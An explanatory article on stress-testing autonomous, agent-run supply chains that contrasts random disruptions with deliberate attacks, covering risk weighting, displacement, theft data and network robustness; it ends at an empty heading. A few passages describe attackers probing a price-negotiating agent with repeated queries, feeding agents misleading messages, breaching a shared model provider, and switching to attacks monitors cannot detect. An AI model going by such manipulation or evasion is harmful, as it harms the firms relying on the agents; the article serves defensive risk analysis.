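# Deliberate attacks and random disruptions in stress tests of autonomous supply chains

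## Autonomous supply chains and how they are stress tested

A supply chain is the network of suppliers, factories, warehouses, carriers and shops through which goods reach a customer. In an autonomous supply chain, software agents make and carry out operating decisions with little human approval. They forecast demand, place orders, choose routes and negotiate prices. Each agent is a program that observes, decides and acts for one role, such as a buyer, a warehouse or a carrier, and many agents now run on a large language model. A stress test is a simulation or exercise that imposes severe scenarios on a supply chain to see whether it can withstand them and recover. Researchers developed such tests mainly for pandemics, natural hazards and supplier failures, which are not deliberately aimed at a target. An attacker can choose where to strike and can also feed false information to the agents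 that run the supply chain.

### What agents decide in late 2026

Research on software agents that run supply chains predates language models. In *Will bots take over the supply chain?*, Xu, Mak and Brintrup (2021) reviewed 132 papers on such agents, the earliest from 1993, and found that industry had been slow to adopt them, usually because of immature technology, poor fit with companies' existing information systems, and distrust of AI. They also distinguish agents that do real work from agent-based models, in which programs only imitate firms so that researchers can explore what-if questions. Stress testers also use agent-based models, and a simulated buyer in such a model may behave quite differently from the agent that does a company's actual buying.

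Negotiation over small contracts is the best-known current use. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), citing Pactum's website, reports that Walmart has deployed the vendor's agents to bargain with thousands of suppliers over "tail spend", the many small purchases at the bottom of a large company's budget. The logistics company C.H. Robinson reports that its agents have delivered more than 80,000 price quotes for ocean and air cargo to over 3,600 customers. A quote now takes two or three minutes, down from one to three days, and the agents have also begun to handle ocean bookings. These systems are in use, but the figures come from the companies that run or sell them.

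Elsewhere, a person still reviews the agent's decisions before they take effect. *Flowr* (2026) describes a system for supermarket chains in which a purchasing agent compares stock with forecasts, picks suppliers on price and reliability, and drafts purchase orders for a person to review. David Vallejo, who heads the digital supply chain business of the software company SAP, told TechTarget that firms can let agents make many low-impact decisions "lights out", with nobody involved, but still want a human to approve decisions that span several companies or affect promises to customers. Josh Medow, whose company Mercury ships medical devices and biological samples, told the same outlet that he will not soon hand over small disruptions such as a delayed flight from Boston to London, where someone has to find another carrier, weigh the customer's options and update the customs broker.

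HFS Research's *The supply chain AI debate is over* reports that 83% of organisations are investing in supply chain AI, but only 13% have completed deployment in any area. A Capgemini survey of 1,000 executives, summarised in MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations*, found that 22% had piloted or implemented agents, up from 16% in 2025. Over the same period, the share expecting a fully automated supply chain within three to five years fell from 37% to 25%.

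In April, the research firm Gartner (2026) predicted that 60% of enterprises using supply chain software will have adopted agent features by 2030, up from 5% in 2025. IT-Online's *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (2026) reports a much more cautious Gartner forecast from October, that by 2030 only 5% of organisations that automate planning will make even a tenth of their planning decisions autonomously. Both could come true, since a company can switch on an agent and still approve nearly everything it proposes. Gartner's (2026) March prediction that companies will resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031 is harder to reconcile with these forecasts. That would give agents exactly the cases that Medow keeps for people. Gieger and Metzger have good reason to be optimistic, since Metzger leads industry AI at SAP, but in *How using autonomous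 AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (2026) they write that most supply chains still depend on people to carry decisions from one disconnected system to the next. The fully autonomous supply chain is therefore still a plan, and for now agents make only narrow decisions alone, inside a larger process that people approve.

A system's autonomy depends on which parts of the work it has taken over. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) adapts earlier scales into five levels. At L1, people plan the work and the agent only executes it, for instance by sending an order for 400 cases that a buyer has already settled on. At L2, the agent also forms the tasks. At L3, it breaks a goal such as "keep the shelves full" into smaller goals, and at L4 and L5 it interprets the goal itself, though people still own the goal at every level. The paper also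 distinguishes authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. A purchasing agent might have authority over every contract below $10,000 and still consult a manager about most of them. The distinction matters for security because authority limits how much a misled agent can spend, while autonomy determines whether anyone sees the order before it goes out.

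### Orders, stock and delay

Much research on ordering decisions, by people and now by agents, uses the Beer Game, a simulation of a supply chain with four stages (retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory), each run by one player. Every simulated week, each player receives goods from the stage above, ships what it can to the stage below, carries any shortfall forward as a backlog, and decides how much to order. Orders and shipments take time to arrive, commonly about two weeks each. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the other players see only the orders from the stage below. Players pay for every case they hold in stock and, usually at twice the rate, for every case they owe, and the team tries to keep the total cost down. In the classic version, the only disturbance is a single increase in customer demand, from four cases a week to eight, after the first few weeks.

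That one step is normally enough to produce the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more at each stage of a supply chain from the customer to the factory. Suppose every stage tries to hold two weeks' worth of demand, so each starts with eight cases. When customers start buying eight cases a week instead of four, the retailer orders eight to replace what it sold and another eight to raise its stock to the new target of sixteen. The wholesaler sees orders jump from four to sixteen, so it now wants 32 cases in stock and orders 40. The distributor, following the same rule, orders 112. Customer demand has only doubled, but the factory receives an order 28 times the old one. Orders then collapse because no stage needs to raise its stock again. Delays make the effect worse because a player still waiting for last week's delivery is tempted to order it again.

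Trumpler and colleagues tested their autonomy measure in a simulated Beer Game and found that more autonomy helped the upstream stages and harmed the downstream ones, though autonomy was only weakly linked to cost overall. The game's main lesson for stress testing is that a disturbance that starts small at one stage can be large by the time it does damage at another.

Stock also decides how long a supply chain can live with a loss. Time to recover is how long a disrupted site or link takes to return to full function. Time to survive is how long the supply chain can meet demand after losing that site or link. Take a plant that needs six weeks to recover and has four weeks of stock behind it. Customers notice nothing for four weeks and then go without for two:

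gap = time to recover − time to survive = 6 − 4 = 2 weeks

If time to survive is longer than time to recover, there is no gap. Ivanov (2025), in *Literature review on the stress tests*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, credits this comparison to Simchi-Levi and colleagues, who applied it to the automotive supply chain in 2015. Their time to recover also ends when a back-up source replaces the lost capacity, so a second supplier who can start in three weeks would close the gap in the example even if the plant were repaired no faster. Ivanov criticizes the method for sorting supply chains into resilient and not resilient without measuring how resilient they are.

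### How a conventional test runs

The term "stress test" is recent in this field. Ivanov traces it to Simchi-Levi and Simchi-Levi (2020), who published *We Need a Stress Test for Critical Supply Chains* during the COVID-19 pandemic and modeled their proposal on the tests regulators imposed on banks after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. David Simchi-Levi has since turned to autonomy as well. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) builds on an article about autonomous supply chains that he wrote with three colleagues for *Harvard Business Review*.

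A tester first maps the network, recording which firm supplies which, how much each site can make and store, what customers demand, and which parts go into which product. This is often the hardest step, since even advanced companies, Ivanov notes, lack full data about their own supply networks. The tester then imposes a shock, such as a six-week closure of one supplier, and runs a simulation, most often a discrete-event simulation, which works through orders, deliveries and stockouts one after another in simulated time. The tester compares the result with an undisturbed run, usually on service (the share of demand met, or of deliveries on time), cost, and time to recover. The choice of measure matters because the fill rate in a warehouse drops as soon as stock is missing, whereas on-time delivery to customers drops later, since goods already on the way keep arriving. The tester can then add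 a remedy, such as a back-up supplier, and run the same shock again.

An early example is Ivanov's 2020 simulation of the coronavirus outbreak, which used synthetic data because real data did not yet exist. He closed and reopened simulated facilities at different stages of a global consumer-goods supply chain, and predicted that the timing would be a major factor in how badly performance suffered.

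Simpler tests leave out the flow of goods. The tester draws the network as points and lines, removes some of them, and checks how much of the rest stays connected. This needs little data, but it can raise a false alarm, since a break in the network may never affect the customer if what was lost is replaced quickly.

Stress-testing methods differ in how they choose the shocks, and the difference matters when an attacker is involved. In many tests, an expert writes the scenario. Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly generates random disruptions. Stochastic optimisation looks for the network design or plan that does best across a set of scenarios, and needs a probability for each one. Robust optimisation needs only a range for the uncertain quantities, which the tester sets, and finds the plan that does best in the worst case within that range. Ivanov objects that robust optimisation tends to give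 quite pessimistic advice, which is a fair objection as long as nobody is choosing the worst case on purpose.

### What the tests have covered

For the Joint Research Centre, Ivanov searched the Scopus database in May 2024 and selected 61 papers on stress tests and closely related resilience analyses. He recorded which kinds of disruption each paper covered, and a paper could count under several.

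| Disruption type | Papers |
|---|---|
| Supplier | 32 |
| Several facilities at once | 21 |
| Long-term crisis | 16 |
| Manufacturing and production | 15 |
| Demand | 8 |
| Workforce | 6 |
| Logistics | 4 |
| Financial | 4 |
| Distribution centre or warehouse | 2 |
| Non-material flows (energy, cash, information) | 1 |

He counted 17 papers that used simulation, 13 network theory, 11 optimisation, 9 artificial intelligence, 6 empirical research, 4 decision science and 11 a mixture of methods. These add up to 71, so he evidently counted some papers more than once.

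Nine of the ten disruption types are defined by where a shock strikes and the other by how long it lasts, so none indicates whether the shock was deliberate. Ivanov's notes on individual papers do include deliberate acts. The only entry under non-material flows is a study by Alikhani and colleagues (2023), whose scenarios include a cyber disruption, an earthquake and the pandemic. Ren and colleagues (2024) simulated blockades of the supply chain for electric-vehicle batteries. The table lists their paper under long-term crises, in the same column as the pandemic studies, and does not show that a blockade, unlike a pandemic, is a government's decision.

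This gap is partly a result of Ivanov's search terms. He searched management, engineering and operations research journals for words such as "resilience", "disruption" and "ripple effect" (the spread of a disruption from firm to firm), but not for "attack", "sabotage" or "cyber", so he would have missed research on attacks that did not use his terms. The review is good evidence that people who stress test supply chains do not sort their scenarios by intent, but weak evidence that nobody has modelled attacks on supply chains. The term "stress test" can cover attacks. One of the definitions Ivanov collected from other disciplines, by Nalic and colleagues (2020) on automated driving, lists network attacks among the things a stress test should cover.

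Many companies do not run even the conventional test. In the Capgemini survey, 78% of executives called geopolitical instability a significant supply chain challenge, but MHL News reports that fewer than half regularly assess their risks, test their dependencies or set targets for reducing high-risk exposure.

### Random disruptions and deliberate attacks

A random disruption is a harmful event whose place, time and size do not depend on the defence or on the test. It can still be more likely in some places than others. Floods are more likely in river valleys, for example, but building a wall in one valley does not move the flood to another. In a deliberate attack, a person or group (the attacker) chooses the place, time or form of a harmful event in order to gain or to cause loss. Arson, a forged invoice and a blockade are therefore attacks, while a clerk's typing error is a random disruption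 even if it does the same damage.

The plant with a six-week recovery shows how much more damage an attacker can do by choosing when to strike. Suppose its stock varies evenly between two and six weeks' supply instead of staying at four. A fire that starts at a random moment leaves a gap of two weeks on average. An arsonist who can read the stock records can wait until only two weeks' supply is left, which makes the gap four weeks. Only the timing of the fire differs, and a stress test that uses average stock would report a two-week gap in both cases.

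In computer security, "supply chain attack" usually has the narrower meaning of tampering with a software component or update so that installing it gives the attacker access. An attacker could reach a purchasing agent this way, through a software library that the agent runs on. The attacker could also burn down a warehouse, falsify a stock count or send a misleading message to an agent that negotiates prices, none of which requires changing any code.

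## Why attack probabilities differ from accident probabilities

A company can allow for an arsonist's timing by simulating the fire at the worst moment instead of an average one. It is harder to decide how likely the arson is. Many stress tests need that number, because they multiply the loss in each scenario by its probability and add up the results:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

The company then spends its money wherever a dollar lowers this sum the most. The argument against treating attacks this way has three premises and a conclusion:

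1. A conventional stress test weights or ranks its scenarios by probability.
2. The weights are right only if acting on the test leaves the probabilities alone, apart from the direct effect of whatever protection the company buys.
3. An attacker chooses a target partly by looking at the protection, and at the test too if the attacker can get hold of it.
4. So a company that acts on the test may change the probabilities of attacks, and the weights it relied on may then be wrong.

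Many stress tests need probabilities, though those based on robust optimisation do not. *Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience* (Smith, Gaiewski and colleagues, 2025) does need them, because it starts from a given level of disruption at one point in a network and works back to the changes most likely to cause it. It identifies Canada, Chile and Mexico as consistent sources of disruption at several levels of loss. This is useful to a buyer worried about random disruptions, but an attacker would want to know which country's failure does the most damage, however unlikely that country is to fail by itself.

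The Iowa model of Akbari and MacKenzie (2025), in *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events*, depends on premise 2. It covers 16 hazards and puts a cyberattack (probability 0.0208) and a bomb attack (0.0238) in the same list as floods (0.4545) and tornadoes (0.6363). Each project k that the state funds multiplies the probability of hazard i by a factor α between 0 and 1:

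pᵢ = p̂ᵢ × αᵢ₁ × αᵢ₂ × …

A project with a factor of 0.5 against bombs would cut their probability from 0.0238 to 0.0119. Because no factor can exceed 1, no project can make any hazard more likely. That is reasonable for tornadoes, but it rules out attackers switching to a cyberattack when a bombing becomes too difficult.

Premise 3 is the one people dispute, and it is not true of every attacker. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, discuss financial firms that run AI agents. Their definition of an intentional event includes the premise, because it requires the trigger to be the attacker's best response to the defender's system. This excludes a thief who takes whichever truck is nearest, since he acts deliberately but does not respond to anyone's defence. Much of the disagreement about probabilities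 comes from different views of how many attackers are like him.

### Rankings that attackers can read

The best-known statement of the argument is a reply. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended the use of probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism, a method whose origins lie in the study of nuclear reactor accidents. They saw "no fundamental difference" between judging the probability of an attack and judging that of a natural or engineering failure. The formula at issue is:

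risk = probability of attack × probability that it succeeds, given that it occurs × consequence of success

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, present several hypothetical cases. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker sees the list. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably would not work, so he carries out the one in the middle. Because he saw the ranking, the attacks that the experts called most likely now have a probability of zero.

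In another case, the attacker has little idea what would work and attempts whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. Any ranking, even a random one, would then prove accurate because the attacker follows it. The experts could write the same list in both cases, and its accuracy would depend entirely on the attacker's decision rule, which the formula omits.

In the third case, an attacker watches a target whose weakness varies from day to day, and strikes only when the chance of success reaches some threshold. Suppose the daily chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An attacker with a threshold of 0.5 waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases the average wait to ten days and the success rate to 95%. An accident on a random day would have a 50% chance of succeeding. The "probability that it succeeds, given that it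 occurs" therefore depends on how patient the attacker is. I would give this case more weight than the two about rankings because it requires only a target that the attacker can watch, not a leaked document.

### What the attacker can find out

Brown and Cox's main example also works if the defender keeps the whole analysis secret. An attacker can carry out one of two attacks, A or B. Both sides initially agree that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. Without any defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can choose either heavy protection against one attack, which cuts deaths from that attack to 100,000 if it succeeds, or light protection against both, which cuts deaths from a successful attack to 200,000. The attacker wants to succeed and does not care how many die.

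If the attacker cannot learn anything more, he chooses B, and the defender should protect heavily against B. Expected deaths are then 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000, compared with 120,000 with light protection against both.

Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, but cannot do the same for A. With probability 0.6 he learns that B will work, carries it out and succeeds. With probability 0.4 he learns that it will fail and tries A instead, which succeeds three times in ten. Success by way of A therefore has a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The lives that each defence saves, on average, are:

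heavy protection against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

light protection against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.12 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting the defence now saves 36,000 more lives, although neither attack has become easier. A defender who protected only against B chose sensibly given what both sides knew at the start, but the attacker acted on something he learned later.

The defender may not know what the attacker can find out. The table extends the example to an attacker who can check whether each attack would work, prefers A if both would, and does not attack if neither would.

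| Expected deaths | Attacker learns nothing | Learns whether B works | Learns whether A and B work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Heavy protection against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The probability of attack A is 0, 0.4 or 0.3 depending on the column, and everything the defender knows is consistent with all three. Brown and Cox call such a collection of possible probabilities an uncertainty set and recommend robust optimisation over it. Here that means light protection against both attacks, which limits expected deaths to 144,000, whereas heavy protection against B could allow 342,000. If the attacker turns out to learn nothing, light protection against both results in 60,000 extra deaths. Ivanov's complaint that robust optimisation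 is pessimistic applies only in that column.

The result depends on how good the light protection is. In the example, spreading the budget over two targets removes 80% of the deaths at each, while concentrating it removes 90% at one. If light protection removed less than 75%, heavy protection against B would again be the better choice in the middle column. The attacker's research also matters only if it can change his choice of target. If it could only move B's chance of success to 0.4 or 0.8, and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, he would choose B whatever he learned, and the simple analysis would be correct.

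Brown and Cox's numbers also do not support their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can check both attacks. The number of attacks is lowest in that case, since only then does the attacker sometimes give up (with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28), but the number of deaths is higher than when he knows nothing, because a well-informed attacker wastes no attempts.

Attackers can probably do this kind of research easily on an autonomous supply chain. Finding out whether a guard will look away is risky, but anyone who can ask a negotiating agent for a quote can ask it a hundred times, vary the wording and see what changes the price. Nagaraj and Lee expect the cost of reconnaissance to collapse for attackers who use AI agents themselves, but they assume this in their model and do not measure it.

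### Concentrating or spreading protection

The preference for spreading holds beyond Brown and Cox's particular numbers. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved the general problem of dividing a limited budget among sites, assuming that damage at each site falls linearly with spending. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on the sites where it reduces expected loss most, whereas the best policy against an attacker is to spread it to lower the damage at the most vulnerable site or sites.

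A hypothetical company has one warehouse at a port, where a disaster would cost $10 million, and another inland, where it would cost $6 million. The company has $3 million to spend on protection, and each million reduces the loss by $2 million at either site. The annual probability of a flood is 2% at the port and 10% inland, so a million dollars saves an expected $40,000 a year at the port and $200,000 inland. The company should spend all the money inland, which reduces the loss there to zero and leaves the potential loss at the port at $10 million.

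An arsonist would then burn down the port warehouse and cost the company $10 million. To minimize the worst loss, the company should spend $2.5 million at the port and $0.5 million inland, so that a disaster at either site costs $5 million. This halves the worst loss but triples the expected flood loss, from $200,000 a year to $600,000. A company that faces both floods and arsonists has to decide how much protection against one to give up for protection against the other, and it can't make that decision from the probability of flooding alone.

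Golany and colleagues add that neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally. In the example, splitting the budget ten to six, in proportion to the value at stake, would leave a loss of $6.25 million at the port. That is more than necessary against the arsonist, and the split would waste money against the flood. Spreading the budget is not always the best defense against the arsonist, either. If the port warehouse were worth $20 million, the whole budget should go there, because the port would still be the worst loss even then.

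Their assumption of steady returns also matters. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on humanitarian logistics, models an opponent whose effort W on a transport link raises the cost of using it by eᵂ − 1 per unit. One unit of effort adds 1.7 to the cost and two units add 6.4, so an attacker does more damage by putting both units on one link than by dividing them between two. The tutorial uses the exponential as a simple stand-in for the way losses compound when everyone depends on one route. If losses do compound this way, a company has another reason not to send all its traffic by one route.

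### Displacement and deterrence

When protection at one target makes an attack on another more likely, the attack has been displaced. When it makes the attacker give up altogether, the attacker has been deterred. Accidents do neither. Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003), in *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, write the expected harm to person i at target t as a product of three terms:

expected harm = πₜ × p₍ᵢ|ₜ₎ × hᵢₜ

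Here πₜ is the probability that the attacker chooses target t, p is the probability that the attack then reaches person i, and h is the harm it does. Reinforcing a building against earthquakes changes only p and h. Reinforcing it against bombs can also lower π for that building and raise π for others. When Citigroup strengthened its tower in New York, society as a whole may have benefited much less than the tower's occupants did, because the work may have made other famous skyscrapers more likely targets.

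This result assumes that attackers want to do as much harm as possible and have limited resources. Keohane and Zeckhauser acknowledge that many analysts doubt the first assumption, since some groups bomb empty buildings to make a point. A cargo thief does not maximise harm either, but displacement still applies to him because he has limited time and compares targets by what he can sell.

Suppose that the attacker in the two-target example can learn nothing but now wants to kill as many people as possible, and can see the defence. If the defender protects heavily against B, attacking B would cause 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 expected deaths and attacking A would cause 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000, so the attacker switches to A. If the defender protects lightly against both, the attacker can cause at most 120,000 expected deaths. Heavy protection against B was the best defence when the attacker cared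 only about success, but it is now much worse than splitting the protection.

Historical records can hide displacement before it happens. Brown and Cox give invented figures for past attacks by skilled and ordinary attackers:

| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
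| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as well as A for both groups, and A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the skilled attackers usually chose it. A defender who sees only that row would protect against A. If the protection moved everyone to B, and each group kept its success rate with B, the share of all attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%. The skilled group's 91% success rate with B rests on eleven attacks, and its members presumably had some reason for preferring A, so the example shows what can go wrong but not how often.

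Companies may also share a target without noticing. Nagaraj and Lee compare an attack on one firm with an attack on a provider whose AI model K firms use. A rational attacker prefers the provider once K exceeds a threshold:

K* = (c + Π − c′ + λv) / λM

In this formula, c is the cost of breaking into the provider, Π the expected penalty for doing so, c′ the cost of attacking a single firm, v the loss from that single attack, M the loss per firm if the attacker breaches the provider, and λ the value the attacker places on each dollar of loss. If λ is 1, M is $1 million, v is $2 million, c is $30 million, Π is $20 million and c′ is $1 million, the threshold is 51 firms. When a fifty-second company puts its purchasing agent on the same model, attacking all of them through the provider becomes more attractive than attacking one, but the chance that the provider ships a faulty update does not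 change.

Doubling the penalty raises the threshold to 71 firms, but below it the attacker targets a single firm instead, which is again displacement. The attacker has only these two options in the model, so it cannot be used to determine when he would be deterred, and its parameters are illustrative. Elsewhere in the paper, Nagaraj and Lee also find displacement between methods. When detection improves, an attacker with a fixed amount of effort switches to attacks that the monitors cannot detect.

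To deter an attacker, a defender has to make every available attack look worse than doing nothing. Brown and Cox point out that revealing credible information about countermeasures can sometimes do this, whereas it would not make a storm less likely. They also argue that the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act weakens infrastructure owners' reason to invest in defences by protecting them against losses, which may leave more attractive targets and make attacks more likely. Insurance against lightning could also make a warehouse owner careless, but it would not change the chance of a strike.

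Other companies' behaviour can then cancel some of the gain. In Keohane and Zeckhauser's model, an attack becomes more likely as more people gather at the target. Suppose a successful attack on a port would cost each firm using it $1 million, and avoiding the port costs a firm $50,000. More firms will use the port until the probability of such an attack reaches 5%, where the expected loss equals the cost of avoiding the port. If better policing cuts the probability, firms that had left return, making the port a more tempting target and raising the probability back to 5%. Policing leaves firms better off only if it keeps the probability below 5% even after every firm has returned.

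### The case for keeping probabilities

Ezell and colleagues have a better case than these examples suggest. They started from the premise that all probabilities are conditional on what the assessor currently knows. A defender does not know where the next attack or the next tornado will strike, and a probability can express her uncertainty about either. Ezell and colleagues also claimed only that expected consequences are a useful first-order indicator. Iowa has one budget for floods and bombs, so officials who refuse to estimate the probability of a bombing still imply an estimate by how they divide the money.

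Brown and Cox's arithmetic supports part of this defence. The defender calculates the expected value of 576,000 lives by giving A and B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Her mistake was to assign B a probability of 1 without asking what the attacker might learn. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model the attacker's future information with decision trees or game trees. Their objection is strongest against analysts who skip this step and ask experts for a probability.

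In adversarial risk analysis, the defender assigns probabilities to the kinds of opponent she might face and the ways that opponent might reason, then derives the probabilities of attack from them. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) applies this method to a convoy choosing a route through a city during an insurgency, and finds in a designed experiment that it gives the convoy an advantage. The paper uses a simple version in which the opponent knows all the payoffs and costs. An opponent who was still learning them would be harder to model but more realistic for most supply chains.

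This only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to estimate how likely each kind of opponent is. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) for the claim that experts predict the acts of nations and combatants slightly less accurately than random guessing would. Tetlock studied political and economic forecasts, which are only indirect evidence of how well a security team can guess a thief's next target. Still, I see no good reason to trust a single probability when two reasonable assumptions about the attacker would lead to opposite decisions. A defender can use probabilities and also check whether changing them would change the decision.

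### What theft figures and official estimates support

A more practical objection to Brown and Cox is that companies routinely insure against crime. Opportunistic thieves are numerous, mostly act separately, and take a little each time, so total losses are fairly steady even though each thief chooses targets. Displacement hardly changes that total. If a better lock sends a thief to the next truck, an insurer that covers both trucks still pays for one theft. But the owner of either truck cannot rely on the market's theft rate to predict her own after her neighbour buys the lock.

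Figures for 2025 support the objection on the number of cargo thefts, but much less on the losses they caused. *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025*, from the insurance data company Verisk, reports that losses rose 60% while the number of incidents held steady. Keith Lewis of CargoNet, the Verisk business that tracks thefts in the United States and Canada, attributes this to criminals who pick extremely valuable shipments instead of taking what they find. An insurer that had extended the previous year's trend would have predicted the number of claims fairly accurately but been far off on their total value.

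The number of cargo theft incidents also stopped being steady in 2026. Verisk's *Incident volume falls as organized crime reshapes cargo theft landscape* reports 767 incidents in the first quarter, down 5.3% from a year earlier, with losses almost unchanged at $131.58 million. In the second quarter, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026), incidents fell 26% year over year to 677 while losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million, so the average loss per incident roughly tripled. A few multimillion-dollar thefts account for much of the rise. Verisk (2026) then counted 547 incidents from July to September, a third fewer than a year earlier.

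None of this proves that thieves were responding to defences. Higher computer memory prices would also lead them to steal fewer, more valuable loads, and the fall in incidents could reflect better policing. The change in method more closely resembles displacement. Freight companies had focused their checks on choosing a trustworthy carrier, and CargoNet expected thieves to get round these checks by misdirecting loads that legitimate carriers were already handling. In September, Verisk described criminals changing the delivery address or the contact after pickup, when a check on the carrier can no longer help. A stress test that took its probabilities from past carrier fraud would give too little weight to this newer method.

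Past rates are least useful for the rarest and largest attacks. Nagaraj and Lee argue that most recorded cyber incidents come from criminals after money, who prefer poorly defended targets at the edge of a system. An attacker who wants to bring down the whole system behaves differently and appears in the records rarely or never. Suppose that such an attack has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would cause a larger loss than any ordinary crime could. The average loss in the worst 1% of years is then the average loss from that attack, and more data on ordinary crime will not improve the estimate. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that testers should specify such scenarios directly instead of estimating them from past incidents. The reasoning is sound if such attackers exist, but the records cannot show whether they do.

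The British government assigns probabilities to attacks as well as accidents, but over a shorter period. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition of the National Risk Register, assessors combine an attacker's intent, the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability into one percentage, and plot it on the same chart as accidents. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) reports that accidents and natural hazards get a probability over five years and malicious risks get one over two years, because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

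Using a shorter period for attacks is a sensible concession, but it makes the chart easy to misread. At a constant rate, a 5% chance over two years is a 12% chance over five, so an attack and a flood in the same column are not equally likely in any given year. The shorter period also doesn't help if the attacker responds within weeks.

The probabilities matter little for some preparations. The UK Government guide recommends planning for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. A company that keeps six weeks of spare parts can use them after a flood or sabotage, and does not need to know which is more likely. It does need to consider sabotage when deciding where to store them, because an attacker who knows about the parts can destroy them along with the factory.

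## Random and targeted loss of suppliers, sites and routes

How much an attacker gains by choosing a target depends largely on how the supply chain is connected. Researchers measure this with a simple network test that leaves out the flow of goods. Each supplier or site is a node, and each supply relationship or route is a link. Researchers delete nodes either at random or starting with the node that has the most links. After each deletion, they measure the size of the largest group of nodes that can all still reach one another. They can also delete links to represent closed roads or shipping lanes.

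If a warehouse supplies 100 shops that have no other links, an accident that removes one of the 101 nodes at random will almost always remove a shop, leaving the other 100 nodes connected. Averaged over all 101 possible losses, the largest connected part has about 99 nodes. An attacker would target the warehouse, which would leave all 100 shops disconnected from one another.

### Networks with hubs

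The classic version of this experiment used computer-generated networks rather than supply chains. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared two such networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, every node had roughly the same number of links. They grew the second by adding nodes that were more likely to link to well-connected ones, which produced a few hubs with very many links and left most nodes with only a few.

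Removing 5% of the nodes at random from the network with hubs did not change its average path, which is the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. The network broke into small pieces after an attack removed about 18% of its nodes, but shrank only slowly under random loss. The even network broke up at about 28% whichever way the nodes were chosen. A network with hubs therefore withstands accidents, which rarely hit a hub, but is vulnerable to attacks on the hubs because they hold it together. The contrast was sharper on a real map of the Internet, where losing 2.5% of the nodes at random left the average path unchanged and losing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it.

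This matters only for supply chains that have hubs, and most of the chains researchers have mapped seem to have them. Perera, Bell and Bliemer (2018), in *Network Science approach to Modelling Emergence and Topological Robustness of Supply Networks*, list studies that found the pattern at Airbus, in the Indian car-parts industry and in several food and retail chains, but Toyota's network did not fit it.

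Thadakamalla, Raghavan and colleagues applied the experiment to a military supply chain run by software agents in *Survivability of Multiagent-Based Supply Networks* (2004), with funding from the US military's UltraLog programme. Their network had 1,000 nodes. For every 25 battalions there were four forward support battalions, which conventionally supply them, and one main support battalion, which supplies the forward ones. They formed the links in three ways: at random, by preference for well-connected units, and by a mixed rule of their own. Under the mixed rule, a battalion's first link goes to a well-connected unit and its second, if it has one, to a unit two steps away. They intended this rule to combine short paths with many local detours.

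Under random loss, the largest connected part of the mixed network shrank almost in proportion to the number of nodes removed. That is close to the best possible result, since the removed nodes themselves are always lost. Under targeted loss, the largest part shrank much faster, and faster than in either of the other two networks. Thadakamalla and colleagues count it in the mixed network's favour that paths within this part stayed shorter than in the other networks once more than 10% of the nodes had been removed. This is weak evidence of resilience, because a small fragment tends to have short paths anyway.

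They then limited how many links each unit could have, which made the network more resistant to targeted loss but lengthened the average path:

| Most links per battalion, forward support battalion and main support battalion | Average path |
|---|---|
| No limit | 4.4 |
| 4, 10 and 25 | 6.2 |
| 4, 8 and 12 | 7.1 |
| 3, 6 and 10 | 8.0 |

(The paper's text assigns the limits in the opposite order, but a main support battalion starts with five links, so a limit of three or four cannot be meant for it.) If every handover takes a day, the strictest limit lengthens an average delivery from 4.4 days to eight. The army accepts slower deliveries every day, even when nobody attacks, in exchange for protection against deliberate attacks.

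The trade-off may be smaller in practice. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) rearranged the links of real supply networks while respecting what each firm needs for production, and concluded that actual networks have an unnecessarily high risk of spreading failures. However, the study scores each firm by how far its failure alone would spread, and an attacker may hit more than one firm.

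### Whether customers can still reach a supplier

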